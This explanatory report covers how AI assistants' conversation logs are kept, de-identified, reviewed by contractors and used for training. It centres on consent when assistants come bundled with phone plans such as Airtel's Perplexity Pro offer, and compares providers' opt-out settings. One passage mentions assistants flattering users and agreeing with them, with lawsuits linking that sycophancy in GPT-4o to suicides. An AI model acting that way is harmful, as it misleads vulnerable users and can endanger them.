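# Conversational AI logs and the limits of consent in bundled phone-plan subscriptions

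## What does an AI assistant record, and how do records become training data?

An AI assistant is a program that answers typed or spoken requests in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are two of the best known. Some phone plans now include a subscription to such an assistant at little or no extra charge. Customers ask the assistants about health, money, work and family, and the companies that run them keep these conversations and often use them to build later versions. People disagree about whether accepting such an offer counts as agreeing to that use, and the answer depends partly on technical facts about what the companies keep and what they do with it.

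In an ordinary two-minute exchange, a woman whose phone plan came with an assistant types that her doctor has put her on sertraline, an antidepressant, and asks whether she can keep taking ibuprofen for her back. The assistant replies that taking both raises the risk of bleeding and suggests that she ask a pharmacist about another painkiller. She then asks what a month of sertraline costs without insurance, since she has just changed jobs.

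The stored record of this exchange is a conversation log, and it holds a good deal more than two questions and two answers. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, a legal scholar's comparison of five widely used chatbots, counts all of the following as part of it:

- the customer's messages and the assistant's replies;
- files and images that she uploads, such as a photograph of the pill box;
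- voice recordings, if she speaks instead of typing;
- the time of each message, her account identifiers and usage logs;
- identifiers of her device, browser or app, and her network (IP) address;
- her coarse location;
- "memory" entries, which are facts or preferences that the assistant's software saves for later conversations, for instance that she takes sertraline;
- safety flags, the marks and scores that automatic checks attach to messages that may involve abuse or danger.

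An AI assistant can collect the most data when the customer uses it on her phone. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, the company may also collect call and message logs, contacts, the names of installed apps and screen content when people use Gemini's mobile apps. The August 2026 version still lists these items. Google gets the customer's general location from her device, her IP address or the home and work addresses saved in her account. It also keeps material that Gemini generates, including chat summaries and "personalized insights", so the record includes statements about the customer that she never typed.

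A voice recording captures hesitation, stress and emotional state as well as words, Christakis points out, and it can pick up other people in the room who have not consented. Gemini can also activate by accident when it detects a noise that resembles its wake phrase, and Google warns that recording may begin a few seconds before activation.

### Answering now and changing the model for later

Companies use a log in two quite different ways, and most confusion about "learning from your chats" comes from running them together.

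An AI assistant runs on a model, which is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them. To produce a reply, the software feeds the model the text of the conversation, the model predicts a likely next word, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. Running the model this way does not change the weights. The model stores nothing from one message to the next, so the software has to send the earlier messages again with each new one. Without them, the model's input would not include what "it" refers to in the woman's second question, about what a month of "it" costs.

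An assistant has to keep some record to hold a conversation, but the record can be short-lived. Even when a customer has switched off saved history, Google keeps her chats for 72 hours and uses the last 24 hours of them as context for replies. Memory entries work similarly. The software adds a saved fact to a new conversation, so the assistant can mention sertraline on Friday because she mentioned it on Monday, without any change to the model.

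Training does change the model. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence with its last word missing: "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model's guesses are largely random. Training adjusts the weights slightly to reflect the patterns in the text, and the guesses get better as this is repeated over millions of sentences. Everyone who uses the resulting version of the model gets the same new weights. Training happens offline, in periodic runs, as Christakis notes, so nothing the woman types this afternoon will reach a stranger through training this evening.

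A company can run an assistant without training on what people write to it, and providers already do this for their business customers. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI does not train on the inputs or outputs of its business products by default, but it may train on individuals' conversations unless they opt out. Perplexity, which runs an AI search assistant, never trains on its Enterprise customers' data, but by default it trains on the data of individuals on both free and paid plans. The company says its core features remain fully functional for people who opt out.

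A trained model can sometimes reproduce text from its training data. OpenAI says that its models keep no copies of this data, and Anthropic, the maker of the assistant Claude, likewise says in *How do you use personal data in model training* that models do not store text "like a database". These statements describe the mechanism fairly, but they do not rule out reproduction. Christakis reports a 2026 study in which researchers at Stanford and Yale prompted commercial models to continue passages from well-known novels. Gemini 2.5 reproduced 76.8 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* with high accuracy. Private chats are much harder to extract because an outsider does not have their opening lines to use as a prompt, and Christakis finds few documented cases of identifiable chats resurfacing from mainstream assistants. The risk for any one conversation is small, and it exists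 only if the conversation was used in training.

### The path from log to training data

Providers say they process logs in several steps before using them to train a model. The order and thoroughness of these steps differ somewhat between companies.

Companies first choose which chats to train on. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and concluded that all six appear to train on consumer chats by default. Anthropic's *Model training notice* lists three ways a chat can qualify for training: the user has allowed it, the user has submitted the chat as feedback, or the company has flagged it for breaking the usage policy. If a ChatGPT user presses thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out.

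Some AI companies have disclosed that they train models on user conversations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the European Union's template for describing training data requires companies to disclose whether they trained a model on user interactions. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI ticked "No" for interactions with that model and "Yes" for interactions with its other products, naming ChatGPT and the coding assistant Codex, and covering text, images, video and audio. The model probably had no public users while it was being trained, so the conversations came from people using its predecessors. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* also lists user data and user interactions among the training sources.

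Filtering and de-identification come next. De-identification means removing names and other direct identifiers from a record. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025) describes how the company separates conversations from user accounts before using them to improve models, and runs a purpose-built tool over its training data to mask personal information. OpenAI has since publicly released a version of this tool, Privacy Filter, which marks eight categories of text: private names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. In OpenAI's demonstration, which uses a work email about a product launch, the filter puts labels in place of the sender's and recipient's names, the launch date, a file number, the email address and the phone number, and leaves the rest unchanged.

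In the exchange about sertraline, the public version of the filter would remove the woman's name if she had signed her message. It would leave the antidepressant, the bad back, the new job and the missing insurance, because none of these falls under the eight categories. Keeping such details has a practical benefit, because a conversation about a drug interaction is of little use for improving answers on that subject if the drugs are blanked out. OpenAI uses a further-trained variant internally, which may remove different details. On a corrected version of a standard test, the filter found about 98 per cent of the identifying passages. OpenAI warns that it can miss uncommon identifiers and that it is "not an anonymization tool".

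Other companies describe this step more briefly. King and colleagues found that Microsoft promises to remove names, contact details, device identifiers and "sensitive personal data" before training, while the documents they read from Amazon, Google and Meta contained no explicit commitment to exclude personal data. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* mentions automated processes that "filter or obfuscate sensitive data" but does not specify which data.

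People then read some of what remains. At Google, reviewers, some of whom work for outside contractors, judge whether replies were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. In the sertraline case, a reviewer might approve the warning about bleeding, find that the price was out of date, and write a corrected answer. Google disconnects chats from the customer's account before sending them to contractors, but what the customer wrote may still identify her. Contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw identifying details, and King and colleagues note that the reporters identified at least one person from the material. A customer has little way of knowing whether anyone has read a given chat, since Christakis's comparison found that providers rarely specify how they select chats for review.

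The last step is fine-tuning, which trains an already capable model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A corrected reply can be used as an example of a good answer, and training then adjusts the model's weights to make similar replies more probable. Ratings are used in a different method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes the kinds of replies that people rated highly more probable. OpenAI takes this feedback from hired trainers, testers and employees, and from users whose settings permit it.

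Companies also use logs in ways that do not change the assistant. Christakis found that companies use the phrase "improve the model" to cover training future models, fine-tuning, building automatic safety checks, and ordinary product analysis and debugging. A customer who reads that her chats "help improve" a service cannot tell from those words which of these four uses the company means.

### Who holds what when a phone company is involved

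A subscription that comes with a phone plan adds a third party. The provider is the company that runs the assistant and holds the logs; Google and Perplexity are among those whose assistants reach customers this way. The operator is the phone or internet company through which the assistant reaches the customer. A bundle is the offer itself, an assistant subscription that comes with a phone, broadband or television plan at little or no extra charge, and claiming is the series of steps by which the customer activates it. In the usual arrangement they hold the following:

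- The customer has her login, the chat history that the app displays, and whatever settings the provider offers for deleting chats or switching training off.
- The operator has her name, phone number, billing details and plan, and normally a record that she claimed the subscription. Its network carries her messages in encrypted form, so it can generally tell that her phone contacted the assistant, and when, but cannot read what she wrote.
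- The provider has her assistant account and the whole conversation log, with the device data, memory entries and safety flags described above.

So the company that bills her each month usually doesn't know about the sertraline. The AI provider doesn't always keep the log to itself, either. Besides reviewers, Perplexity shares information with service providers such as payment processors and customer support. It also has agreements with outside AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, that forbid them to keep Enterprise data or train on it. Its help page mentions no equivalent for individual subscribers.

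An operator can also build an assistant into its own app and rent the model behind it. If that model is Claude, then under Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* the operator is the "controller" of the personal data, the legal term for the party that decides why and how to use it, and customers must look to the operator's policy instead of Anthropic's. Two assistants that look identical on a phone can therefore store their logs with different companies, under different terms.

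Companies usually justify their use of personal data by consent, because a person's agreement can make a use acceptable when it would otherwise be an intrusion. American practice has also long relied on what King and colleagues call "notice and consent", in which the company publishes what it does and customers decide whether to use the service on those terms. Under contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, the test is whether information flows according to the norms of the setting in which the person shared it. Consent is only one condition those norms may impose.

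## How does an assistant come with a phone plan, and what does the customer agree to?

In July 2025 Bharti Airtel, India's second-largest mobile operator, offered all its customers a free year of Perplexity Pro, the paid version of Perplexity's search assistant. Airtel (2025) put the number of customers at 360 million, across its mobile, Wi-Fi and satellite television services. Perplexity normally charged Rs 17,000 a year, about $200. Customers could claim the offer from 17 July 2025 to 16 January 2026, and each free year began on the day of the claim, so the last ones end in January 2027.

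The paid version can lead people to put more into their logs. According to Gadgets To Use's *Airtel's One-Year Free Perplexity Pro Subscription* (2025), it came with a research mode, a choice of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and analysis of PDFs, spreadsheets, images and audio files. A customer who uses the file analysis may give Perplexity her bank statements or laboratory results as well as her questions.

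### From the Airtel app to a Perplexity account

Customers could claim the subscription only in Airtel Thanks, the app in which they manage their Airtel account. On their pages about the offer, Airtel and Perplexity describe these steps:

1. The customer opens Airtel Thanks and logs in with her Airtel number. Airtel's ordinary customer terms apply, as they do whenever she uses the app.
2. She goes to a section labelled "Claim OTTs and more" (OTT is the Indian trade term for streaming video) and taps the card for Perplexity Pro.
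3. She taps "Claim Now" and then "Proceed". She is now taking up the offer on Airtel's conditions: she can claim once, cannot pass the subscription to anyone else, and must remain an active Airtel customer for the full twelve months.
4. The app sends her to Perplexity, where she signs in with a Google or Apple account or creates a new one. Perplexity's terms of service and privacy policy apply from here on, and the account she opens will hold her conversation log.
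5. Perplexity asks for a payment card. It added this step about five months into the offer.
6. Perplexity emails her a message titled "Welcome to Pro", and Airtel Thanks marks the offer as "Redeemed".

Terms about conversations first appear at the fourth step, where the sign-up page normally links to the company's policies. A customer can continue without opening them, and nothing she has read by then is likely to have prompted her to look. Airtel answers thirteen questions on its page about the offer, including advice to avoid VPNs and to connect to an Indian network when roaming, but none concerns privacy or the use of data. Perplexity's *Airtel Promotion Frequently Asked Questions* covers eligibility, logins and lost access. On its main support page for the offer, Perplexity encourages participants to read its full terms, but the reason it gives is to understand "promotion eligibility,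 restrictions, and limitations".

Neither company lists a step where the customer decides whether Perplexity may train on what she writes. Training is on by default, so to stop it she has to find the setting in her account afterwards and switch it off. Mohit Chawdhry, a technology policy specialist interviewed by the news site The Secretariat for *Airtel Is Giving Free Perplexity AI*, thought the average user would probably not do that. People at the time were looking for other problems. Gadgets To Use, for example, asked in its headline what the catch was, and checked for hidden charges, card details and what happens when a phone plan lapses.

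The default matters more for business customers than the offer pages suggest. Perplexity opened the promotion to Airtel's business and enterprise customers, but only for Perplexity Pro, not the Enterprise version, which is exempt from training. A small firm that claimed the free year for its staff therefore got the consumer default, which allows training.

### The card requirement

When the offer opened, customers did not need to give payment details. In December 2025 Perplexity began emailing Airtel customers, "You need to add a valid payment method to continue your trial" (Business Today, *Need more free Perplexity Pro?*, 2025). Perplexity said it was changing how trials work "to protect the program for legitimate users". It would charge nothing during the free year, but the subscription would then renew automatically unless the customer cancelled.

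Many customers felt misled. Padmanabhan (2026), in *From 'free for a year' to card-on-file*, quoted one who lost Pro access after three months and wrote that "this is not what was promised". Another was asked for a card about six months after activating the subscription. Airtel's web page on the offer mentioned the card by then, but Padmanabhan found in January 2026 that the Airtel app still showed the original terms, which did not mention a card.

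The companies also gave conflicting accounts of what would happen when the free year ended, so a customer who read them all could not have been sure whether she would be charged. Airtel told Padmanabhan that it had not changed the commercial terms and that customers would not be charged by default. Perplexity said in its email that the subscription would renew automatically. Airtel's offer page said that the subscription renews on the monthly or annual cycle the customer selected at activation, and ends if she selected none.

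Shiv Putcha of GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' trade association, called the change "just plain wrong". Putcha told Padmanabhan that the offer was false advertising if the companies had planned the change from the start, and that they owed customers an explanation if they had changed their minds. Perplexity had changed the sign-up process, Putcha noted, but "ultimately, the customers are Airtel's". Tarun Pathak of Counterpoint Research also placed more of the burden on the operator, because customers take up the offer there. But Pathak saw a reasonable business purpose in the card requirement, since it shows Perplexity which users are serious about paying.

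The change also applied outside India. In Britain, O2 customers could get a free year of Perplexity Pro through the operator's Priority rewards scheme, and O2 told them that Perplexity would require a payment method from 5 March 2026. O2 said Perplexity had imposed this rule on all Pro users. Anyone who declined would drop to the free version, and their data would "not be lost". That reassures people who want their old conversations, but it also means the log outlasts the benefit that led them to start it.

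The episode matters for conversation data because a card ties the account to a person's legal identity, where previously Perplexity might have had only an email address. Perplexity also evidently had a way to contact customers during the offer, ask them for something and withhold the service until they responded. It could have used the same method to ask whether they wanted their conversations used for training.

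### Jio and Google AI Pro

Airtel's rival Reliance Jio followed in October 2025 with a longer offer of eighteen months of Google AI Pro, a paid plan that gives fuller access to Gemini. Two Google vice presidents, Woodward and Ben-Yair (2025), announced in *Partnering with Reliance to bring the best of Google AI* that the offer would start with customers aged 18 to 25 and then extend to every eligible Jio user. Sharma reported that extension in *Jio Extends Free Google AI Pro to All 5G Users*.

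According to Jio, a customer needed an unlimited 5G plan of Rs 349 or more to get the offer and had to keep one without a break for the whole eighteen months. Jio valued the subscription at Rs 35,100, or Rs 1,950 a month, several times the price of the cheapest qualifying plan. To claim it, the customer opened the MyJio app, tapped the Gemini banner and registered with a Gmail ID, which was a shorter process than Airtel's. In the steps Jio published, the customer does not enter a payment card or make any choice about data.

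Jio customers register with a Gmail ID, so they usually attach the assistant to a Google account that they have had for years, with their email, photos and documents in it, whereas a Perplexity account opened for the Airtel offer starts empty. The Jio package also includes Gemini inside Gmail and Docs, and 5 terabytes of storage. Someone who fills that space with family photographs has a reason to keep her Jio plan, and then to pay Google, that has little to do with the assistant.

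Jio has since closed the general offer (Baburajan, 2026, *How Telecom Operators Are Monetizing AI*), but customers who already claimed it keep it as long as they meet the conditions. The first of their eighteen-month subscriptions will expire around the end of April 2027.

From 4 November 2025, OpenAI gave Indian users a free year of ChatGPT Go, a cheaper paid tier, directly rather than through a phone operator. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026), the subscription renews at Rs 399 a month unless the user cancels. So a free year can turn into a monthly bill even without a phone plan. With a phone plan, the assistant also comes recommended by a company that the customer already pays and probably trusts.

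### Other ways to combine an assistant with a plan

Airtel and Jio gave customers what amounts to a voucher for another company's service. Other operators have integrated the assistant more closely into something they sell.

KT, a South Korean operator, includes an assistant in the price of a phone plan. Telecompaper's *KT adds Google AI subscription and insurance benefits to mobile plan* describes a package that costs 120,000 won a month and includes Google AI Plus, a smaller subscription than AI Pro, with 400 gigabytes of storage. The package also takes up to 5,500 won a month off phone insurance. A customer comparing plans sees one price for all of this, and the assistant is one line in the description.

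Baburajan reports that Deutsche Telekom's T Phone 3, which starts at €149 in Germany and nine other European markets, has Perplexity's assistant built in. The owner can use it to look things up, manage appointments and translate text from the phone's own interface. Deutsche Telekom later added a T Phone 3 Pro and a tablet, and included eighteen months of Perplexity Pro with its AI phones. Someone who buys the phone for its low price gets the assistant even if she has no interest in it.

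Some operators run an assistant under their own name. SK Telecom, also South Korean, offers A. (pronounced "A dot"), which searches, manages schedules and summarises phone calls, and had 10 million monthly users by January 2026. Baburajan notes that it combines SK Telecom's technology with models from abroad. Deutsche Telekom has Magenta AI, which customers can use in its app without buying a new device. Its Slovak subsidiary has opened the assistant free of charge to other operators' subscribers, according to Telecompaper's *Slovak Telekom offers AI assistant to other operators' customers*. The assistant there no longer depends on a phone plan and works more like an advertisement for the operator.

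In November 2026 the French operator Orange launched two "superapps", under its Orange and Sosh brands, with a service called Orange IAs that resells several companies' models. Users can choose among ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Mistral, or use ready-made assistants for summarising documents and planning trips. A basic version is free, and Orange and Sosh subscribers can add a fuller version for €10. People who are not Orange customers can also use the apps.

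| Kind of bundle | Example | Who runs the assistant | Who contracts with the customer for it | Separate act of acceptance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voucher for an outside service | Airtel, Jio | Perplexity; Google | Perplexity; Google | Yes: she claims it and signs in |
| Subscription priced into a plan | KT | Google | KT for the plan, Google for the account | Partly: she picks the plan, then probably signs in to Google |
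| Assistant built into a handset | T Phone 3 | Perplexity | Deutsche Telekom for the phone, probably Perplexity for the assistant | Unclear: the assistant arrives with the phone |
| Operator's own assistant | A., Magenta AI | The operator | The operator | Probably: she opens the app and starts using it |
| Several models in an operator's app | Orange IAs | Orange, with outside models | Orange | Yes for the €10 version; unclear for the free one |

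Baburajan and Telecompaper describe what these products include and cost, but not their sign-up screens, so the entries marked "probably" are inferred from how such products usually work.

Some operators provide the assistant themselves, so an SK Telecom customer who asks the company's assistant, A., about a medicine is sharing that question with the company that bills her. To summarize a call, A. also has to process what both people said, and the other person may use a different operator and may never have heard of A.

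### What passes between the operator and the provider

Neither Airtel nor Perplexity states on its offer pages what data the two exchange, but the way the offer works allows some conclusions.

Airtel Thanks marks the offer as "Redeemed" and lets a customer who dropped out halfway resume with a "Recover Account" button, so Airtel's systems must store the status of each claim against a phone number. Perplexity has to learn that a visitor qualifies, but it does not need her phone number for that. It tells customers that there is "no such thing as an Airtel-linked email" and that they may log in with any address.

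Two companies can run such an offer with very little data. Revolut's *Perplexity Pro 2 Months Free Trial* sets the terms for a promotion in Italy in which the bank's app gives each customer an individual code and Perplexity's page applies it automatically. The code shows that the customer qualifies without naming her. But Revolut can know which customer received which code, and Perplexity can know which account used it, so the two could match a bank customer to her conversations by comparing lists. Airtel's offer may work the same way, though neither Airtel nor Perplexity has described the mechanism.

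The operator and the AI provider probably continue to share some information after a customer claims the subscription. Airtel requires customers to stay with it for twelve months, and Jio requires an unbroken 5G plan for eighteen. To enforce either rule, the operator must tell the provider when someone has left, or the provider must ask. It is uncertain how strictly Airtel enforced its rule. Gadgets To Use reported at launch that Perplexity Pro would stay active after an Airtel plan ran out, but that Airtel might revoke it if the customer did not renew. To revoke one person's subscription, Airtel would have to identify her claim to Perplexity.

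Much less is known about what data Perplexity sends to Airtel. Airtel would find it useful to know how many customers use the assistant and how often, and Perplexity could supply those figures without revealing what anyone wrote. The Secretariat found that both companies' terms permit them to use customer data to improve services and potentially for commercial purposes. Airtel says that it does not sell personal information but may share it with affiliates and partners, and The Secretariat could not determine whether that might include behavioural data or prompts. The pages on the offer do not mention Perplexity sending conversations to Airtel, and the bundle can work without this.

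Airtel has been more explicit about data sharing in other bundles. Under its *Terms and Conditions* for a prepaid recharge that comes with insurance, a customer who chooses the recharge authorises Airtel to share her details and documents with the insurer so that it can activate the policy. Airtel may have included this clause because the insurer needs to know whom it is insuring, which requires more data than the Perplexity offer does. Still, the clause shows that Airtel can tell customers about such a transfer in one sentence.

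Revolut's terms for the Perplexity trial separate the two companies more clearly. Revolut tells customers that it will process their data under its own privacy notice, that Perplexity may also collect personal data and send them marketing, as Perplexity's notice explains, and that Revolut is not a party to their agreement with Perplexity. These terms protect the bank from liability, but they also let the customer know, before she leaves the bank's app, that a second company may collect her data under its own rules. Airtel makes the same separation less directly, calling Perplexity "an independent third-party company" under a question about whom to contact with technical problems.

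Airtel says in a general privacy statement that it can terminate a contract with a third party that does not follow Airtel's privacy practices. This probably does not cover Perplexity, since Airtel describes it as independent and refers customers to it for anything about the service itself. A supplier that handles data on Airtel's behalf would be in a different position from a company that collects data under its own policy.

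Orange raises different questions because it offers both the assistant and the phone plan. Baburajan describes the superapps as a way to earn advertising revenue and make personalised telecom offers, but does not say whether Orange uses conversations for either purpose. Orange also passes requests to several outside companies' models, and contracts that customers do not see determine how long those companies may keep the requests.

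### Why the companies make these offers

Operators have given away subscriptions for years, and Indian phone plans often come with Netflix or Amazon Prime Video. The Secretariat notes that only about 18 per cent of the country's 547 million streaming viewers pay for a subscription, so a free one appeals strongly. Airtel was also trying to get ahead of Jio. Outlook Business' *Airtel beats Jio to AI chatbot punch with Perplexity tie-up* describes a "fierce battle for market share" between them, when the press was speculating that Jio would distribute ChatGPT.

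Baburajan argues that Jio used Gemini more to move customers onto better plans and keep them there than to earn money from AI directly. Airtel, by contrast, gave Perplexity Pro to mobile, broadband and television customers alike, which supports its efforts to sell several services to the same household. In Airtel's launch statement, its managing director, Gopal Vittal, said the aim was to help customers "navigate the emerging trends in the digital world".

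AI providers make these deals to gain users. Perplexity has no phones or operating system of its own on which to place its assistant, and Chawdhry called the Airtel deal its easiest way onto millions of Indian devices. BusinessGhana's *Perplexity sees India as a shortcut in its race against OpenAI*, citing estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, puts worldwide in-app revenue in the second quarter of 2025 at $773 million for ChatGPT and $8 million for Perplexity. Perplexity had earned almost nothing from its app in India. Google had similar motives, and PPC Land's *Google intensifies OpenAI competition with 18-month Gemini Pro offer in India* calls the Jio deal Google's most aggressive attempt yet to win consumers there.

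Chawdhry pointed out that the offer gave people access to leading models they had never been able to use. Kalindhi Bhatia, a lawyer who works on AI regulation, told The Secretariat that it could help with translation, research and writing, particularly in a country where mobile internet is cheap and widespread but many people lack advanced digital tools. Bhatia also advised people to enter as little personal, financial or health information as possible, which is sensible but reduces the benefit.

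Perplexity got the growth it wanted. Begeek's *En Inde, le pari fou de Perplexity commence enfin à payer* (2026) cites Sensor Tower estimates of 56 million downloads in India during the seven months in which customers could claim the offer, more than nine times as many as in the period before. Downloads of ChatGPT and Claude stayed roughly level over the same months, so the rise did not come from a general surge of interest in AI. New downloads fell by more than 90 per cent after the offer closed, but the app still had about 14 million monthly users in July 2026.

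Revenue has been slower to arrive. Appfigures, another analytics firm, estimates that Perplexity's net monthly revenue from its mobile app in India rose from $34,000 in January 2025 to $156,000 in July 2026, or about one US cent per active user. These estimates probably miss subscriptions that Perplexity bills on its own website. Begeek cautions that part of the increase may come from people who did not cancel in time when their free year ended, and Sensor Tower cannot separate them from people who chose to pay.

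Critics have suggested that customers get the assistant partly in exchange for their conversations. *"Free AI" for data* (2025), from the Indian legal news site The Leaflet, describes the deal as free AI in return for user data. Storyboard18's *Airtel's bold bet* argues that Perplexity needed such data to improve its recommendations and that Airtel offered "one of the largest data farms in the world". These are commentators' interpretations, but in the launch statement Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, spoke of making accurate AI accessible to more people. A company with few users also has good reasons to give its product away, even if it never trains on their chats.

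Perplexity could gain users and training data together, because it could train on the conversations of every new user who left the default setting unchanged. The app averaged about 2.6 million monthly users in India in the first half of 2025 and had 22 million by October.

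## What may the provider do with the conversations, and can they be taken back?

A customer who claims Perplexity Pro through Airtel gets the same data terms as a user of the free plan. Perplexity's training default covers the Free, Pro and Max plans, and the company mentions no exception for subscriptions that come through an operator.

A subscriber can stop Perplexity from training on her data by turning off a toggle labelled "AI data retention" on the Preferences page of her account settings. The label is confusing because the toggle controls training, and Perplexity does not say that turning it off shortens how long it keeps her conversations. It may still process them to run the service, comply with the law and improve its products. Opting out also affects only later conversations. Someone who claimed the offer in July 2025 and found the toggle in December had already supplied five months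 of conversations, and Perplexity states that training data it has already collected "cannot be deleted or removed".

The setting applies only to individual users, so a small-firm owner who gave Airtel's free year to six employees has to ask each of them to opt out. A firm that moves down from the Enterprise version to a consumer plan has the same problem, because its staff then get the consumer default and must opt out themselves.

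### Google's terms for Gemini

Google's notice for Gemini covers Jio customers. It describes training without distinguishing between free and paid personal accounts, and lists subscription details only as information that Google collects. Accounts that an employer or school manages may have different terms, and Google leaves their settings to the organisation's administrator.

A setting called Keep Activity controls most of what Google does with the chats in a personal account. While it is on, Google saves the customer's chats, along with any files, photos and screens she shares, and may train models on them. It deletes them after 18 months unless she chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit. If she turns the setting off in Gemini Apps Activity, Google keeps new chats for 72 hours and does not train on them, unless she sends feedback.

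If she turns off Keep Activity, her new chats also stop appearing in her history, and the Gemini app loses its connection to Google Workspace, so it cannot look something up in her email. Gemini Spark, which carries out tasks in a remote browser, stops working. Christakis calls this a structural dilemma, because many people return to old threads to continue a piece of work or a health question, and they can do that only if they accept the wider use of their chats. A customer who wants privacy for one conversation can open a temporary chat, which Google does not use for training.

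Some uses of the chats continue whatever the subscriber chooses. Human reviewers may still read them to protect Google, its users and the public. Google also says that it processes chats to create anonymised data for improving its services, and that the Gemini settings do not control this. It does not explain in the notice how it anonymises them.

Google does not use audio recordings, or video and shared screens from the voice feature Gemini Live, to improve its services unless the customer turns that use on. Written transcripts of the same conversations fall under Keep Activity, so Google may train on them by default. It may also train by default on chats that a customer imports to Gemini from another assistant, even if she had opted out of training at the first company.

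### How other providers compare

Two studies compare the large providers, and neither covers Perplexity. King and colleagues read the policies of six American developers as they stood in May 2025 and found that all six train on conversations by default. Christakis examined ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, xAI's Grok and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek, using documents and screens he collected between 1 and 23 February 2026. He also found training by default, although DeepSeek describes its default less clearly. Both studies establish what the companies say they may do, but neither could check what happens inside their systems.

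| Assistant | Plans on which training is the default | How to switch it off | What the customer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Free, Pro and Max; never Enterprise | Account settings, Preferences, "AI data retention" | No core features |
| Gemini | Free and paid personal accounts; work and school accounts may differ | Gemini Apps Activity, "Keep Activity" | Saved history, Workspace connection, Gemini Spark |
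| ChatGPT | Free, Go, Plus and Pro | Settings, Data Controls, "Improve the model for everyone" | Nothing; history stays |
| Claude | Free, Pro and Max | Settings, Privacy, "Help Improve Claude" | No stated features |

Paying customers therefore get no better default than free ones at any of these four companies. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system, in which businesses are excluded from training unless they opt in, while the public has to opt out.

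Anthropic changed its policy on training with Claude chats during the period that the studies cover. Until September 2025 it did not train on consumer chats unless the user submitted feedback, which had attracted privacy-conscious customers. It then required existing users to accept new terms by 28 September, on a screen where the "Help Improve Claude" toggle was already on. New users see the choice when they sign up. Christakis considers this one of the more visible opt-outs, and neither Airtel nor Perplexity lists a similar step for Airtel customers. But people who had chosen Claude because it did not train on their chats had to notice the toggle and turn it off to keep their chats out of training.

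Anthropic also ties training to storage. The company may keep conversations in its back-end systems for up to five years if the training toggle is on, and for 30 days if it is off. The customer can read her old chats in the app either way, so she wouldn't notice the difference in daily use. If she is happy to help improve the model but doesn't want the company to hold her medical questions until 2031, she has to delete those conversations one by one, which overrides the five-year period. If she reopens an old chat, her current training setting applies to it.

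Feedback can undo an opt-out at several companies. OpenAI may train on a whole conversation if the customer rates a reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down. xAI has a similar rule, which Christakis notes is stated on a help page but not beside the opt-out. If a Google customer has turned Keep Activity off and then reports a bad answer, Google receives the last 24 hours of her chats, including any files, and may keep them for three years, disconnected from her account. Companies need some context to understand a complaint, but most people who press thumbs down probably think they are rating one reply.

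The opt-out is least clear at xAI and DeepSeek. In January 2026, the social network X, through which many people use Grok, changed its terms so that users' "content" includes their prompts and Grok's replies, and gave itself a licence to use that content for any purpose. Christakis thinks this may undermine the privacy setting that X still offers. DeepSeek grants a right to opt out but does not clearly explain where to do so.

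Finding the terms takes work even at the better-documented companies. King and colleagues had to read six documents for OpenAI alone, and nearly every company described some of its practices only on a secondary page or in a list of frequently asked questions. Amazon's written policies do not mention training on chats, so the researchers relied on a notice in the chat window. They add that most companies email customers when the main privacy policy changes substantially, but not when a secondary page does.

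Phone plans often cover whole families, and AI companies' policies vary more for children than for adults. Google trains on the chats of 13- to 18-year-olds only if they opt in. Microsoft does not train on the chats of signed-in users under 18. Anthropic does not accept users under 18, though it did not check users' ages when they opened accounts. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI accepted users from age 13 and described no separate rule for teenagers, so King and colleagues infer that all three probably trained on teenagers' chats by default.

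### Why providers want the conversations

Companies give reasons for training on chats besides needing more text. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* presents the 2025 change as a way to build more capable models and strengthen safeguards against scams and abuse. Google says training on chats helps make Gemini's replies safer and more accurate, and helps it learn which of its models can best answer a given question. Microsoft argues that a wider range of conversations helps its models handle regional languages and local cultural references. That argument has some force in India, where many people speak languages that have much less text online than English.

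Real conversations can also expose faults that a company's own testers would miss. OpenAI has reviewers read real chats partly to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter users and agree with whatever they say. Lawsuits have linked sycophancy in an earlier model, GPT-4o, to several suicides. Sycophancy does the most harm in long, emotional conversations, and it would be harder to correct if a company could never read them.

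But these benefits do not depend on training being the default. King and colleagues object that the name of OpenAI's switch, "Improve the model for everyone", makes refusal look selfish, a technique that researchers on manipulative design call guilt-shaming. They also point out that companies describe the gains to users but leave out the risks, so nobody can judge whether the exchange is a good one. OpenAI's figures on how many users turn the setting off would show how many people the wording and the default affect.

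### Who else can see a log

In September 2026 the technology site 404 Media published *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), which is based on leaked instruction guides, internal messages and real prompts. It describes a programme in which OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to review ChatGPT conversations. Each reviewer reads a real prompt, which can include a whole conversation, writes a summary of what the person wanted, and then rates and criticises several possible replies.

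The reviewers do not see usernames, and OpenAI first runs the chats through a version of its Privacy Filter. But the screen sometimes also shows a summary of the user's "memories", covering what she has used ChatGPT for before and, in some cases, where she may live. So a contractor who opens the exchange about sertraline and ibuprofen might also learn the woman's city and that she has been looking for work. Removing her name from the message does little to prevent this, because those details come from her other conversations. OpenAI tells reviewers to escalate any task that contains personal information, which suggests it expects some to get through.

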